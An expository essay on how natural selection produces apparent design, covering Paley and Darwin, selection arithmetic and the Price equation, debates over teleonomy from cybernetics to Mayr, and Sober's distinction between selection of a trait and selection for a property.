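# Adaptation without an optimizing organism: selection, design and purpose in evolutionary biology

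## The appearance of design and how natural selection works

In evolutionary biology, an adaptation is a trait that organisms have because it helped their ancestors to survive or reproduce. Eyes and wings are the usual examples. The lens of an eye focuses light on the retina, and the iris narrows the pupil when the light is strong. A bird's wing has the curvature, lightness and feathers that flight requires. These parts suit their uses and each other so well that they look designed, and biologists describe them much as engineers describe machines, saying that the iris is for controlling light and the feathers are there to give lift. But natural selection, the process that produced these traits, has no aims, and a swallow can feed its chicks without any idea of leaving descendants. Biologists and philosophers have long disagreed about what it means for a trait to have a purpose, whether selection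 maximizes anything, and when an organism that behaves as if it had a goal really has one.

### Paley and Darwin

William Paley, an English clergyman, argued in *Natural Theology* (1802) that such traits reveal a designer. A walker who finds a stone on a heath may suppose that it has always lain there, but this would not explain a watch. The watch's wheels and spring have the shapes and positions needed to tell the time, and it would not work otherwise, so the walker infers a maker who understood its construction and intended its use. Paley thought the inference from an eye was at least as strong. He also imagined a watch that could produce other watches, and concluded that this would only increase the finder's admiration for the maker's skill.

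Darwin's theory starts with copies that differ in ways that affect how many further copies each one leaves. Paley's self-copying watches had no such differences. In *Natural Selection*, the fourth chapter of *On the Origin of Species* (1859), Darwin asks the reader to suppose that deer become more common in the season when wolves are hungriest. The swiftest and slimmest wolves then have the best chance of surviving, some of their young inherit the build, and after many repetitions a new variety may form. Darwin called this preservation of favourable variations and rejection of injurious ones natural selection. He took the word "selection" from breeding, where a breeder may methodically select greyhounds to produce a faster breed, whereas no one selects the wolves. He also describes an intermediate case, in which men who simply keep their best dogs change the breed "without any thought of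 modifying" it.

In *The Autobiography of Charles Darwin*, Darwin (1958) recalled that Paley's argument had once seemed conclusive to him. He later thought it failed because the hinge of a bivalve shell, unlike the hinge of a door, did not need an intelligent maker. He saw no more design in the action of natural selection than in the course of the wind. In the sixth chapter of the *Origin*, he listed the eye's "inimitable perfection" among the main difficulties for his theory. He answered that many small improvements could accumulate, each useful when it arose.

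### What selection requires

Darwin had no sound theory of inheritance, and the modern vocabulary comes from genetics. A gene is a stretch of DNA that affects one or more traits. Its place on the chromosome is its locus, and its alternative forms in a population are alleles. An organism's genotype is the set of alleles it carries, and its phenotype is the body and behaviour that develop from that genotype in a given environment. Haploid organisms such as bacteria carry one copy of each gene, while diploid ones such as humans carry two, one from each parent.

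Milk digestion in adults illustrates these terms. Most mammals stop making lactase, the enzyme that breaks down milk sugar, after childhood, but some human populations that kept cattle have alleles that keep adults producing it. Graham Coop, in Biology LibreTexts' *One-Locus Models of Selection*, describes one such allele that is absent from Central European remains more than 5,000 years old and now has a frequency above 70% in many European populations. People differ in whether they carry the allele (genotype) and in whether they can digest milk as adults (phenotype). This variation is heritable because children tend to resemble their parents in this respect.

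Selection does not strictly need genes, though. The geneticist Richard Lewontin reduced the requirements to three: individuals vary, offspring resemble their parents more than they resemble unrelated individuals, and different variants leave different numbers of offspring. He held that these conditions are both necessary and sufficient for evolution by natural selection. In the chapter *Evolution and Natural Selection*, the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith uses a population of four to show that they do not guarantee change. Two individuals are large, two are small, and all reproduce asexually. The large ones leave three offspring between them, two large and one small, and the small ones leave only one, which is small. All of Lewontin's conditions hold, yet the next generation again has two large and two small members.

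The Price equation, which George Price published in 1970, makes the cancellation visible. It splits the change in a population's average for some trait Z into two terms:

change in average Z = Cov(Z, W) + E_W(ΔZ)

Here W is an individual's number of offspring divided by the population average. The covariance measures the extent to which individuals with more of the trait reproduce more. The inheritance term is the average difference in the trait between offspring and their parents, weighted by W. If large counts as 2 and small as 1, the covariance is +0.25 and the inheritance term is −0.25.

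Selection can also keep a population from changing. When diploid individuals with two different alleles at a locus have higher fitness than those with two copies of either one, both alleles persist at steady frequencies. Peter Gildenhuys points out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* that the same equations describe this case and an allele sweeping through a population, with one fitness value changed. It would therefore be odd to say that selection stops when the frequencies settle.

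Fitness is reproductive success, and the word has more than one use. Realized fitness is the number of offspring an organism leaves. Expected fitness is an average over the possible outcomes, so an organism with an even chance of leaving ten offspring or none has an expected fitness of five. The difference matters because accidents also change populations. For example, lightning may kill the faster of two wolves. Genetic drift is change in a population's make-up caused by such accidents, and it is strongest in small populations, where a few chance deaths shift the proportions most. One common way to distinguish selection from drift, which Gildenhuys credits to John Beatty and Roberta Millstein, treats selection as sampling that discriminates between types and drift as sampling that does not.

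Some cases are hard to classify as selection or drift. Denis Walsh, André Ariew and Mohan Matthen describe a population in which one type leaves six offspring in warm years and four in cold ones, while the other does the reverse, and both kinds of year are equally likely. They argue that this could count as either. Gildenhuys replies in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that it must be selection under the standard equations for type frequencies, since the weather favours one type or the other every year. The disagreement is partly about which mathematics to use, because the Price equation allows either answer, depending on whether a researcher chooses to include the weather in expected fitness.

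### A 1% advantage

Suppose a large haploid population contains two types, A and B, which copy themselves exactly. Fitness here means the average number of offspring per individual, W_A for one type and W_B for the other. If A makes up a fraction p of this generation, its fraction of the next is

p′ = pW_A / (pW_A + (1 − p)W_B)

Let W_A be 1.01 and W_B be 1, and let A start at 1%. One generation later it stands at about 1.0099%. Following p directly is clumsy, because the gain depends on where p already is: at 50%, A gains about a quarter of a percentage point per generation. The odds, p/(1 − p), behave more simply. Dividing A's new fraction by B's gets rid of the shared denominator and leaves

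p′/(1 − p′) = (W_A/W_B) × p/(1 − p)

The odds therefore grow by a factor of 1.01 every generation, whatever p is, and their natural logarithm rises by ln(1.01), or 0.00995. At 1% the odds are 1 to 99. At 99% they are 99 to 1, which is 9,801 times as large. The journey takes

ln(9,801) / ln(1.01) ≈ 924 generations

A variant with a 1% reproductive advantage spreads slowly when it is rare and again when it is nearly universal. It takes 241 generations to rise from 1% to 10% of the population, 442 to go from 10% to 90%, and another 241 to reach 99%. With a 10% advantage, the total falls from 924 generations to about 96.

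Real advantages can be far larger. Coop's chapter in Biology LibreTexts describes a macaque that was infected with a virus related to HIV and given an antiviral drug twelve weeks later. A resistance mutation that was undetectable in week 13 had reached about 65% of the viruses by week 16 and all of them by week 20. If the mutation began as one copy among 150,000 when treatment started, and a viral generation lasts a day, the formula implies that resistant viruses multiplied nearly 1.6 times as fast per generation as the rest. Experimenters also use changes in frequency to estimate advantages. For *Molecular Specificity, Convergence and Constraint Shape Adaptive Evolution in Nutrient-Poor Environments*, researchers mixed evolved yeast with a labelled reference strain, counted at least 100,000 cells per sample over about twenty generations, and calculated the advantage from the slope of the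 log ratio of evolved to reference cells.

The calculation ignores drift, which is a serious omission while a variant is rare. J. B. S. Haldane worked out in 1927 that a single new copy with a 1% advantage has only about a 2% chance of escaping accidental loss, so most favourable mutations disappear.

No individual in this calculation aims at anything. An A organism only has to leave 1.01 offspring on average. It need not compete with B organisms, detect them or gain from the spread of its own type. The formula calculates A's share of the next generation from its present share and present fitness, with no term for the future. The population takes 924 generations to reach 99% A, and each organism lives through only one of them.

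### Useful now, or there because it was useful

Biologists use "adaptation" for both a process and its product. The spread of the lactase allele through cattle-keeping populations is the process. The product is the trait, adult milk digestion, which is common in those populations because past selection favoured it for the food it made available. In this second sense, a trait counts as an adaptation because of its history of selection, and present usefulness is neither enough nor required.

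The macaque's virus shows why usefulness is not enough to make a trait an adaptation. The resistance mutation first arose through a copying error, not past selection, though it was useful at once because the drug was present. By week 20 every virus had the mutation because it had been useful. A trait can also be useful for a very long time without having arisen for that use. Darwin's example was the gaps between the skull bones of young mammals, which let the head deform during birth. Earlier writers had admired the gaps as an adaptation for that purpose. But young birds and reptiles, which only have to get out of a broken egg, have them too, so Darwin inferred that the gaps came from the way skulls grow and that mammals later benefited from them.

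Armour plates on sticklebacks illustrate the reverse. In the sea the plates protect these small fish from predators, but populations that colonized freshwater lakes have repeatedly lost them. In an experiment that Coop describes, researchers put fish with different versions of the gene responsible into four freshwater ponds. Fish with two copies of the full-armour allele fell from 55% of the juveniles to 21% of the adults. Their armour was still an adaptation, a product of selection in the sea, although in the ponds it seems to have been a burden. (Fish with one copy of each allele did best of all, so the plates may not be the whole story.)

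### Where the optimizing might happen

If an eye is a good solution to a problem, we can ask what did the optimizing. There are three candidates, and a claim about one can easily be mistaken for a claim about another.

One is the population process, in which fitter variants replace less fit ones over many generations. The results can resemble those of a search for better designs. In the haploid example, the population's average fitness rises from 1.0001 to 1.0099, though whether selection has that effect in general is a harder question. Darwin wrote of natural selection as "daily and hourly scrutinising" every variation, as if it were a supervisor, but the process in his account consists only of births, deaths and inheritance.

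Another is the organism's behaviour as an observer describes it. Darwin remarked on how anxious bees are to save time, since they cut holes at the base of certain flowers when they could, with a little more trouble, enter by the mouth. An ecologist might calculate which way of feeding yields the most nectar per minute and find that bees come close to it. This would show that the bees' behaviour closely matches a formula, even if bees had no notion of a minute. Observers can say similar things about plants, which have no brains.

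The remaining place is inside the organism, in goals that it represents. An organism represents a goal when some internal state stands for an outcome and the organism uses that state to steer what it does. People plainly have such goals. Godfrey-Smith stresses in *Evolution and Natural Selection* that selection, which has no foresight, built brains that can plan and can reject an idea without trying it out. But a represented goal need not be reproduction. Darwin suggested in the *Autobiography* that selection had shaped animals to take pleasure as their habitual guide, for instance in eating, and that pain and hunger also drive them. He thought that a dog blindly follows its strongest impulses, whereas a man looks backwards and forwards and compares his desires. On that account, an animal may want food without ever wanting offspring, even if wanting food helped its ancestors to leave offspring.

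Darwin studied pollination in holly, whose trees are either male or female. He found a female sixty yards from a male, examined the stigmas of twenty of its flowers under a microscope, and saw pollen on every one, although the wind had been blowing toward the male for days. Bees had carried the pollen while looking for nectar. In Darwin's account, selection over many generations had made such flowers attractive to insects. An observer could describe the tree as offering nectar in exchange for pollination, but the tree did not represent this exchange or anything else. If the bees had a goal, it was to get nectar, and they picked up the pollen by accident.

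## Teleonomy and the attempt to discipline purpose language

A biologist who writes that a turtle comes ashore to lay her eggs seems to explain the journey by something that has not happened yet. Philosophers call such explanations teleological, from *telos*, the Greek word for an end or goal. Many of them wanted biologists to write instead that the turtle comes ashore and lays her eggs. The evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr (1992), in *The Idea of Teleology*, objected that this closes off the question of why turtles make the journey. Between 1943 and 1970 several writers kept the language of goals and tried to state when it applies. Their effort produced the word "teleonomy", which refers to the apparent purposefulness of living things, understood as a product of natural causes and not of foresight. Its users have never agreed on what it covers.

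### What was wrong with the older teleology

The most common complaint about purpose language was that it seemed to imply backward causation. If laying eggs explains why a turtle swims to the beach, a later event seems to cause an earlier one. Tugby, in *Teleology*, replies that a knife can have the function of cutting even if it never cuts anything, and then there is no future event to be the cause. Likewise, a turtle that dies on the sand before laying any eggs still came ashore to lay them, so whatever caused her to swim there must have existed while she was swimming.

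Earlier writers had answered this question poorly. Some proposed special forces. Around 1900 the embryologist Hans Driesch attributed development to an "entelechy", and soon afterwards the philosopher Henri Bergson attributed evolution to an *élan vital*. *Organisms as Agents* (Nahas 2025) recounts Mayr's 1974 complaint that these forces merely replaced one unknown with another. Others, who supported orthogenesis, believed that an inner drive pushed lineages along set paths, even when the results were not adaptive. According to Mayr, closer study of the fossils showed that the perfect series they described did not exist, and no genetic mechanism could have supplied the drive.

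A replacement had to avoid these mistakes and still distinguish the turtle from a marble that rolls to the bottom of a bowl. Cases such as a thermostat, a homing missile, a heart and a polar bear's white fur are harder to classify.

### Steering by error

During the Second World War, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build a device that would predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. They also wrote a short paper with the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943), which Pickering traces to this work in *The Birth of Cybernetics*. The paper helped to found cybernetics, the study of control in machines and animals. It classifies behaviour by what an observer can detect from outside, leaving internal structure aside.

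In their scheme, behaviour is active if the object itself supplies the energy. Active behaviour is purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed to a goal. They define a goal as a final condition in which the object reaches a definite relation in time or space to another object or event. Purposeful behaviour is teleological if negative feedback controls it, so that the remaining error corrects what the object does next. A thermostat set to 20 degrees, for example, turns the heating on at 18 and off at 20. A homing missile turns in response to signals that have already reached it, so no future event has to act on the present.

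The thermostat and the missile therefore qualify, as does the turtle if she corrects her course by what she senses. The definition of a goal fits the missile better than the thermostat, since a warm room is not a relation to another object. The marble is passive because gravity moves it, and fur does not behave at all. The heart is harder to classify. Rosenblueth and colleagues deny that a clock's performance is purposeful, since it is orderly but leads to no final condition, and a steady heartbeat is much the same. The reflexes that adjust the heart rate to keep blood pressure stable would qualify. A snake's strike at a frog counts as purposeful but not teleological, because it is too fast for the snake to correct.

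A machine that overcorrects in response to feedback swings more and more widely around its target. Similarly, when patients with cerebellar disease lift a glass of water to drink, it swings more widely as it nears the mouth, until the water spills. Rosenblueth and colleagues suggested that the cerebellum mainly controls feedback in purposeful movement.

The weak point is the phrase "may be interpreted", which they conceded was vague. It lets the observer choose the goal. The exclusion of the marble did not last either. Nahas notes that in 1950 Rosenblueth and Wiener allowed some passive behaviour to be purposeful, including the movement of a compass needle towards north. It is then hard to see why a marble's movement to the bottom of a bowl should not be purposeful too.

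### Nagel's marble problem

The philosopher Ernest Nagel tried to define goal-directedness by how a system is organized. He said that goal-directed behaviour is plastic and persistent. It is plastic if the system can reach the goal state by different paths or from different starting positions. It is persistent if, within limits, the system adjusts to disturbances that would otherwise keep it from that state. Nagel's example was the water content of human blood, which stays at about 90%. When the level changes, the kidneys alter the rate at which they remove water, and the muscles alter the rate at which they release it.

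The thermostat, missile and turtle pass both tests. The heart takes part in several such systems. Fur makes no adjustments and has no state to reach, so it fails. Unfortunately, the marble also passes, because it reaches the bottom from anywhere on the side of the bowl and returns there after a push.

Nagel therefore added that the variables governing the system must be independent, meaning that any value of one is compatible with any value of the others at the same moment. Bedau, in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, gives a counterexample to each possible reading of this requirement. If two independent variables are enough, a pendulum hanging from a rubber band counts as goal-directed, because temperature changes its length while gravity pulls on the bob. If the system must have two independent forces that restore it to the goal state, a steel bob swinging above a magnet still counts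 as goal-directed.

In the last version of his account, Nagel required the disturbing and restoring variables to be independent except for the balance the system itself brings about. He had in mind a steam engine with a governor, whose spinning arms spread as the engine speeds up, reducing the flow of steam. With the governor disconnected, any engine speed is compatible with any spread of the arms. Bedau replies that the disturbances of a marble in a bowl and its tendency to return become independent in the same way if someone shatters the bowl.

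Nagel could have counted the marble as goal-directed, but he thought the concept would then apply to almost every process and distinguish nothing. Saying that a system has a goal only when people care about the outcome doesn't help either, because undiscovered organisms presumably have goals too. Bedau blames the attempt to define goals without mentioning value. A stable water level is good for an animal, but no position is good for a marble. His diagnosis is plausible, but it gives up the purely descriptive definition Nagel wanted.

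### A word for everything adapted

The biologist Colin Pittendrigh proposed "teleonomic" in 1958, in a chapter on adaptation and behaviour. The psychologist Floyd Allport had coined "teleonomy" in 1937 for describing people by the purposes they seem to pursue, but Nahas finds no evidence that Pittendrigh knew this. Pittendrigh wanted a term for all end-directed systems that would let biologists describe the end without treating it as a cause (quoted in Hennig 2011). He called the view he rejected Aristotelian. This was unfair to Aristotle, whose teleology, as Mayr points out, was mostly about the development and adaptation of living things.

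Pittendrigh held that an organism is adapted insofar as it is organized, and that organization is always for something. His term "teleonomic" therefore covers the turtle's journey, the heart and the white fur, as well as thermostats and missiles. He credited the engineers who built goal-seeking machines with making talk of purpose respectable. The term excludes the marble because nothing has organized it for an end. But he never explained what makes organization end-directed, and Nahas observes that he applied the idea equally to an army and a room.

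In *Adaptation and Natural Selection* (1966), George C. Williams used "teleonomy" to name a science whose central question is what function a trait serves. It covers hearts, fur and egg-laying journeys, but not marbles or thermostats. Like Darwin in his discussion of the gaps in the skull, Williams did not think a benefit was enough to show that a trait is an adaptation. A flying fish must return to the water or die, but gravity brings it down, so biologists need not look for an adaptation that does so.

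The molecular biologist Jacques Monod went further in *Chance and Necessity* (1970). He held that every living thing has a purpose or project, which is essentially to pass on the information characteristic of its species to the next generation. He called any structure or activity that contributes to this teleonomic, including static anatomy such as fur. In his view, artefacts also have purposes, because they are products of what living things do. Mayr complained that Monod had simply given adaptation another name.

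### Mayr's programs

Mayr wanted the word "teleonomic" to apply only to processes and behaviour. He defined a teleonomic process as "one that owes its goal-directedness to the operation of a program", and a program as coded or prearranged information that leads a process toward a goal. A closed program is contained entirely in the DNA, and he thought most insect instincts were of this kind. An open program takes in information during life. A gosling, for example, is disposed to follow a parent but learns from experience which object to follow. Programs can also be laid down in the nervous system, like the one that controls a male turkey's display.

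Mayr also used the program to explain goal-directed behaviour without backward causation. The program is material and exists before the process begins, so the turtle's goal is already coded in her when she starts to swim. Natural selection shaped the program through the results of earlier turtles' journeys. Feedback may keep her on course, but Mayr denied that it was the essence of goal-directed behaviour, because something must first start the behaviour and set its goal. A thermostat's feedback, for example, can hold a room at 20 degrees, but the person who sets the dial chooses that temperature.

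Mayr contrasted teleonomic processes with "teleomatic" ones, which reach an end state through natural laws alone. In an interview with Web of Stories, he gave the examples of a stone dropped on the floor and a red-hot piece of iron that cools to room temperature. The marble is also teleomatic. Critics objected that, since a falling stone is predictable, it might as well be "programmed" to fall. Mayr answered that a stone that falls on a mountain path and kills a walker would then have a program for killing that person.

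In this scheme, fur is an adapted feature, but it is not teleonomic because it does not do anything. The heart carries out a teleonomic process, the circulation of blood. In 1974 he counted some artefacts as teleonomic, including loaded dice, but by 1992 he regarded them only as analogues.

| Case | Rosenblueth and colleagues | Nagel | Pittendrigh | Mayr | Monod |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marble in a bowl | No | Meant to be excluded | No | No, teleomatic | No |
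| Thermostat | Yes | Yes | Yes | Analogue only | As a product of life |
| Homing missile | Yes | Yes | Yes | Analogue only | As a product of life |
| Turtle coming ashore | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Heart | Its regulation only | As part of a system | Yes | Its activity only | Yes |
| White fur | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |

The example of fur separates writers who were analysing goals from those who were really discussing functions. The philosopher Okasha (2022) remarks in *Goal Attributions in Biology* that we can sensibly ask what a stag's antlers are for, but not what their goal is.

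The writers would give the turtle different ends, even though her row shows them agreeing. By the feedback definition, her goal is to reach the beach. For Mayr it is to lay her eggs, the act that completes the program, and for Monod it is ultimately to pass on her species' information. Freshwater plankton show that such differences matter. They move up and down each day, and experiments with artificial lights can show that they are keeping the light around them roughly constant. The philosopher Larry Wright took this to be the goal of the movement and a steady oxygen supply to be its function. Okasha thinks the advantage is more likely to be avoiding predators. Either way, an observer could know exactly what the plankton were tracking without knowing why selection had favoured the behaviour.

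### Does the program explain anything?

Mayr's account depends most heavily on the program, which critics have called a metaphor. Nahas, drawing on the historian of science Evelyn Fox Keller, argues that genes have to be both the controllers and the things controlled. A computer program also has an author who wants something done. Natural selection is not an author, but if the genetic program is like a computer program, its purpose seems to come from one.

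Mayr had already replied that he was not speaking figuratively. He argued that biologists and information theorists mean the same thing by "program", and that something can be a program regardless of its origin. This answers the charge of anthropomorphism but makes his treatment of machines hard to defend. A missile with a guidance computer literally runs a program, so if origin is irrelevant, the missile should be as teleonomic as the turtle.

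Mayr's account also risks circularity, because he admits that biologists infer the program from the behaviour it is supposed to explain. Nagel made the related objection that, since nobody observes the program, people must be judging goal-directedness in some other way. Okasha answers that Nagel confuses what makes a process goal-directed with how we find out that it is. That seems right, since doctors recognized infections before they could see bacteria. But bacteria could later be identified independently of the symptoms, and Mayr needed a similarly independent way to identify a program. Because a program may be in the DNA, in the nervous system or partly learned, the term comes close to meaning whatever inside the animal produces the behaviour.

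Nagel's other counterexample was the knee-jerk reflex, which looks programmed but does not seem directed at anything. Mayr accepted some reflexes as teleonomic, such as the blink that protects the eye, but thought the knee jerk might be an irrelevant by-product of the nerves, like the sound of a heartbeat. His answer is reasonable, but it distinguishes the two reflexes by their usefulness rather than by whether a program runs them.

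A broader objection is that the new word only renamed the problem. Pittendrigh's term let biologists mention ends without embarrassment, but without defining what an end was. The embarrassment faded in the 1970s, when philosophers such as Wright argued that a trait can exist because of what it does without any reversal of cause and effect. Mayr replied that he had never offered "teleonomic" as a substitute for "teleological". He meant it to pick out one of several things that people had lumped together, and the contrast with teleomatic processes helps to make that distinction. Okasha raises the deeper concern that Mayr and Nagel both assumed they already knew which processes were goal-directed and tested their definitions against those cases. If goals are partly something that people project onto nature, then the conviction that a marble has none is not neutral evidence.

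### The revival

"Teleonomy" became rare after the 1970s but returned in *Evolution "On Purpose"* (2023), a volume edited by Peter Corning and others, for which Okasha wrote his sceptical chapter. Corning uses the word for an internal purposiveness that evolved by natural selection and now helps to direct it. Mayr had treated goal-directed behaviour as a product of selection, but Corning stresses that it is also one of the causes, because what animals do affects which of them survive.

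The spread of adult milk digestion fits this description, since people who kept cattle for their own purposes gave the lactase allele its advantage. But few Darwinians would deny this. In Darwin's own example, wolves had to chase deer before selection could favour the swift ones. How much such behaviour alters the course of evolution over long periods remains an open question, and biologists can investigate it without settling what "teleonomy" means.

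Nahas criticizes the word for a different reason. He agrees that organisms really are purposive, but thinks Pittendrigh and Mayr were wrong to model them on machines. An artefact's purpose depends on someone who makes or uses it. A torpedo, for example, has its target because a naval officer chose one. Mayr gave the genetic program the officer's role, whereas Nahas argues that the goal must belong to the organism itself, as an agent. This would explain why the turtle differs from the missile, if someone can say what makes a turtle an agent without assuming that she has goals.

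## Selection of a trait and selection for a property

Mayr compared the knee jerk to the sound of a heartbeat, a by-product of something useful. Hearts that pump blood also thump, so pumping and thumping spread through a population together. Biologists nevertheless say that hearts evolved because they pump. In *The Nature of Selection* (1984), the philosopher Elliott Sober explained this by distinguishing selection of a trait from selection for a property, and illustrated the distinction with a child's toy.

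### The sorting toy

Sober (2010) describes the toy again in *Natural Selection, Causality, and Laws*. It holds large red balls, medium yellow balls and small green balls. Disks divide the inside into levels, and each disk has smaller holes than the one above it. Someone turns the toy upside down and shakes it until all the balls are at the top end, then turns it upright and shakes it again. The red balls stay at the top, the yellow ones stop in the middle, and the green ones reach the bottom.

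The balls at the bottom are all small and all green, but they fell through because they are small. Repainting a ball would not have changed whether it fell through. In Sober's terms, there is selection of green balls but selection for smallness only.

There is selection for a trait in a population if having the trait causes organisms to survive and reproduce better there. There is selection of a trait, as Sober (2008) defines it in *Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism*, if organisms with the trait have higher expected fitness on average than organisms without it. The trait need not cause this difference. Organisms with the trait may do better on average because of something else they share, so "selection of" does not imply "selection for".

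Sober's definition of adaptation includes the same causal condition. A trait is an adaptation for doing something only if there was selection for it because it did that thing. The heart is therefore an adaptation for pumping blood and not for making noise.

The toy leaves out reproduction. Luque (2016), in *From Toys to Games*, objects that it makes selection look like a filter, whereas selection can happen without removing anything. In his computer game, each blue ball makes two copies per generation and each red ball makes one. Starting from one of each, there are 81 blue balls and 16 red ones after four rounds, and no ball has died. All the balls are the same size and the copying rule depends on colour, so there is selection for being blue. The distinction still holds, because it depends on what causes success, not on whether anything is filtered out.

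### How useless traits spread

Two common genetic mechanisms can spread a trait that does not itself help its bearers reproduce. One is pleiotropy, in which a single gene affects several traits. Cats with the dominant allele for white fur are often deaf, because the pigment cells missing from their coats are also missing from their inner ears, where they are needed for hearing. A breeder who picks white kittens will therefore get more deaf cats without selecting for deafness.

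The other is hitchhiking, in which an allele spreads because it sits near a favoured one on the same chromosome. Segments are swapped between paired chromosomes when parents make eggs and sperm, but stretches of DNA that lie close together are usually inherited together. If a new mutation spreads quickly, the alleles that were near it when it arose therefore spread with it.

The lactase allele carried neighboring variants with it as it spread. In 2004, Todd Bersaglieri and colleagues examined 101 variable sites across 3.2 million DNA bases around the lactase gene. Among people of northern European descent, about 77% of the chromosomes carried the same version of this region, largely unbroken for more than a million bases. Recombination would have broken up so long a block if it had become common slowly, so they inferred strong selection within the past 5,000 to 10,000 years. There was selection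 of every variant on the block but, as far as anyone knows, selection for only the one that keeps adults producing lactase.

The researchers could not have identified the responsible variant from the length of the block. The length shows that some variant on that stretch of chromosome helped its carriers, but any variant inherited along with it would show the same pattern. The case for the lactase variant also rests on its effect in the body and on the history of dairy farming.

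Hitchhiking tends to weaken as recombination separates the neighbouring variants. Pleiotropic effects are harder to separate because both come from the same gene, and removing the harmful one may take a further mutation elsewhere in the genome.

### Heavy coats that spread although they are harmful

A passenger can spread even if it does harm. The following bears are invented, as are their chances of surviving a winter:

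| | Heavy coat | Light coat |
|---|---|---|
| Warm coat | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Thin coat | 0.45 | 0.50 |

Suppose that only two of the four types exist, 100 bears with warm, heavy coats and 100 with thin, light ones. After the winter, 80 of the first type and 50 of the second are alive. The share of heavy coats has gone from 50% to

80 / (80 + 50) = 61.5%

Warm coats have increased in frequency by exactly the same amount, because the same bears have them. The Price equation doesn't distinguish the two traits either, because its covariance term measures selection of a trait. If survival stands in for number of offspring, the covariance with relative fitness is 0.115 for both heavy coats and warm coats.

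Among bears with equally warm coats, a heavier coat lowers survival by five percentage points, from 0.85 to 0.80 if the coat is warm and from 0.50 to 0.45 if it is thin. Among bears with equally heavy coats, warmth raises survival by 35 points. An observer who compared only the heavy-coated bears with the light-coated ones would find survival rates of 0.80 and 0.50, and might conclude that weight helps. That 30-point difference is the 35 points gained from warmth minus the five lost to weight.

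So there is selection for warmth, selection against weight, and selection of heavy coats. If all four types had started in equal numbers, heavy coats would have fallen from 50% to 48.1%, while warm coats would have risen to 63.5%.

The useful comparisons involve types of bear that don't exist in the two-type population. A biologist could approximate them, for instance by fitting a few warm-coated bears with a weighted harness. If a few bears of the missing types turned up naturally, statistics might be enough. In 1983, Russell Lande and Stevan Arnold published a method that estimates how each trait affects fitness while holding the other measured traits constant. For the bears, the coefficient for weight would be −0.05. But the method needs at least some animals without the usual combination of traits, and it can only control for traits that someone has measured.

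Selection for a trait can also leave its frequency unchanged. If weight reduced survival by 35 percentage points instead of five, warm, heavy bears would survive at 0.50, the same rate as thin, light ones. Neither type would become more common relative to the other, although warmth would still save bears and weight would still kill them. Sober gave a similar example in 1984, with one type more vulnerable to disease and the other to predators. Jeler, in *Trait-centered vs. fitness-centered definitions of natural selection*, uses it against philosophers who define natural selection by differences in overall fitness. Their definition implies that there is no selection in such a population, which seems strange when the two types are dying for different and regular reasons.

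### Fodor's argument

In *Against Darwinism*, the philosopher Jerry Fodor denied that evolutionary theory was entitled to talk of "selection for", because this made the theory "intensional". A statement is intensional if it can go from true to false when one description in it is replaced by another that fits exactly the same things. "Animals with pumping hearts became common" stays true if "thumping" replaces "pumping", but "There was selection for pumping hearts" becomes false. Fodor could not see how a mindless process could select for pumping hearts without also selecting for thumping ones.

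He developed the argument with the cognitive scientist Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini in *What Darwin Got Wrong* (2010). Sober reconstructs it for two traits, T and T*, that occur in exactly the same members of a population:

1. If there is selection for T but not for T*, some claims about what would have happened otherwise must be true. For example, if the two traits had come apart, T would have spread and T* would not.
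2. Such claims can be true only if natural selection is an agent with intentions, or if there are laws about selection for traits.
3. Natural selection has no mind.
4. There are no laws about selection for traits.

It follows that there is never selection for T without selection for T*. This goes further than saying that biologists cannot find out which trait mattered, since it denies that there is anything to find out. (In a later debate with Sober, Fodor said that the book did not deny this, and that its thesis was only that there could be no theory of selection for traits.)

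The argument for the fourth premise is that a trait's usefulness depends on circumstances. Being big helps some animals and harms others, so there can be no law that being big is better. Fodor compared this with getting rich. People get rich by inheritance, hard work or highway robbery, and nobody expects a general theory to explain all of these.

Sober accepts the first and third premises. His main reply is that selection for a trait is the same thing as the trait's causing better survival and reproduction. Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini allow that there is a fact about which traits cause reproductive success, and they even describe how to find it. For example, someone who gets tipsy on whisky with ice can try the whisky alone and then the ice water alone. But anyone who grants that pumping blood helped animals to reproduce, and that thumping did not, has already granted that there was selection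 for pumping and not for thumping. Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini ask for a further mechanism by which selection distinguishes the two traits. Sober answers that there can be none, because selection for a trait is nothing beyond the trait's causing reproductive success. The toy likewise needs no mechanism besides its holes to keep colour from affecting what passes through.

This seems decisive against the claim that there are no facts about selection for traits. It does not settle whether there can be a theory of them, so Sober also attacks the fourth premise. The pull of gravity on the Earth depends on many other bodies, but there is still a law of gravity, with variables for their masses and positions. Sober objects to Fodor's example of size for the same reason, because the laws Fodor rejects leave out the environment, including the animal's other traits.

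His example of a generalization that includes the circumstances is R. A. Fisher's 1930 model of the sex ratio. Suppose a generation of 60 males and 40 females has 120 young. Each has one father and one mother, so the males average two offspring and the females three. If mating is random, and sons and daughters take the same resources to rear, a parent who has only daughters can expect more grandchildren than one who has only sons, so there will be selection for producing daughters. The model applies to any species that meets these conditions, and it implies selection for producing sons if the proportions are reversed.

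Sober thinks the argument fails whether or not Fisher's result, which is mathematical, counts as a law. If laws have to be discoveries about the world, then models like Fisher's support claims about what would have happened without being laws, and the second premise is false. If mathematical truths can be laws, the fourth premise is false. He also thinks that one law need not cover all cases of selection, since a theory can say that several different conditions are each enough to produce it.

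Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini also objected to the toy. A cook who sieves flour wants the small grains, while a prospector who pans for gold wants the large pieces, so what a sieve selects for seems to depend on what its user wants. Sober agrees that someone has to stipulate whether reaching the bottom of the toy counts as winning, but either way, size makes the difference and colour does not. With organisms, no one has to stipulate anything, because the outcomes in question are survival and reproduction.

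*Does teleology hang on in Venice?* (2010), a post on the philosophy blog Evolving Thoughts, raises a different doubt. It argues that every physical difference between organisms probably has some effect on selection, and that we almost never know enough to say which one mattered. It concludes that talk of "selection for" reflects our way of describing organisms. The point about evidence is a good one. The bear example is easy only because its survival rates were made up, and estimating such rates for real animals can take years. But the conclusion doesn't follow. If the sound of a heart did very slightly affect survival, there would be very slight selection for or against it, whether or not anyone measured it.

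### Properties that nobody could separate

Traits that always occur together in nature can often be separated in a laboratory. Sober suggests muffling the sound of a heart without stopping it. Geneticists can take two genes that are always found together and disable one, then the other, then both.

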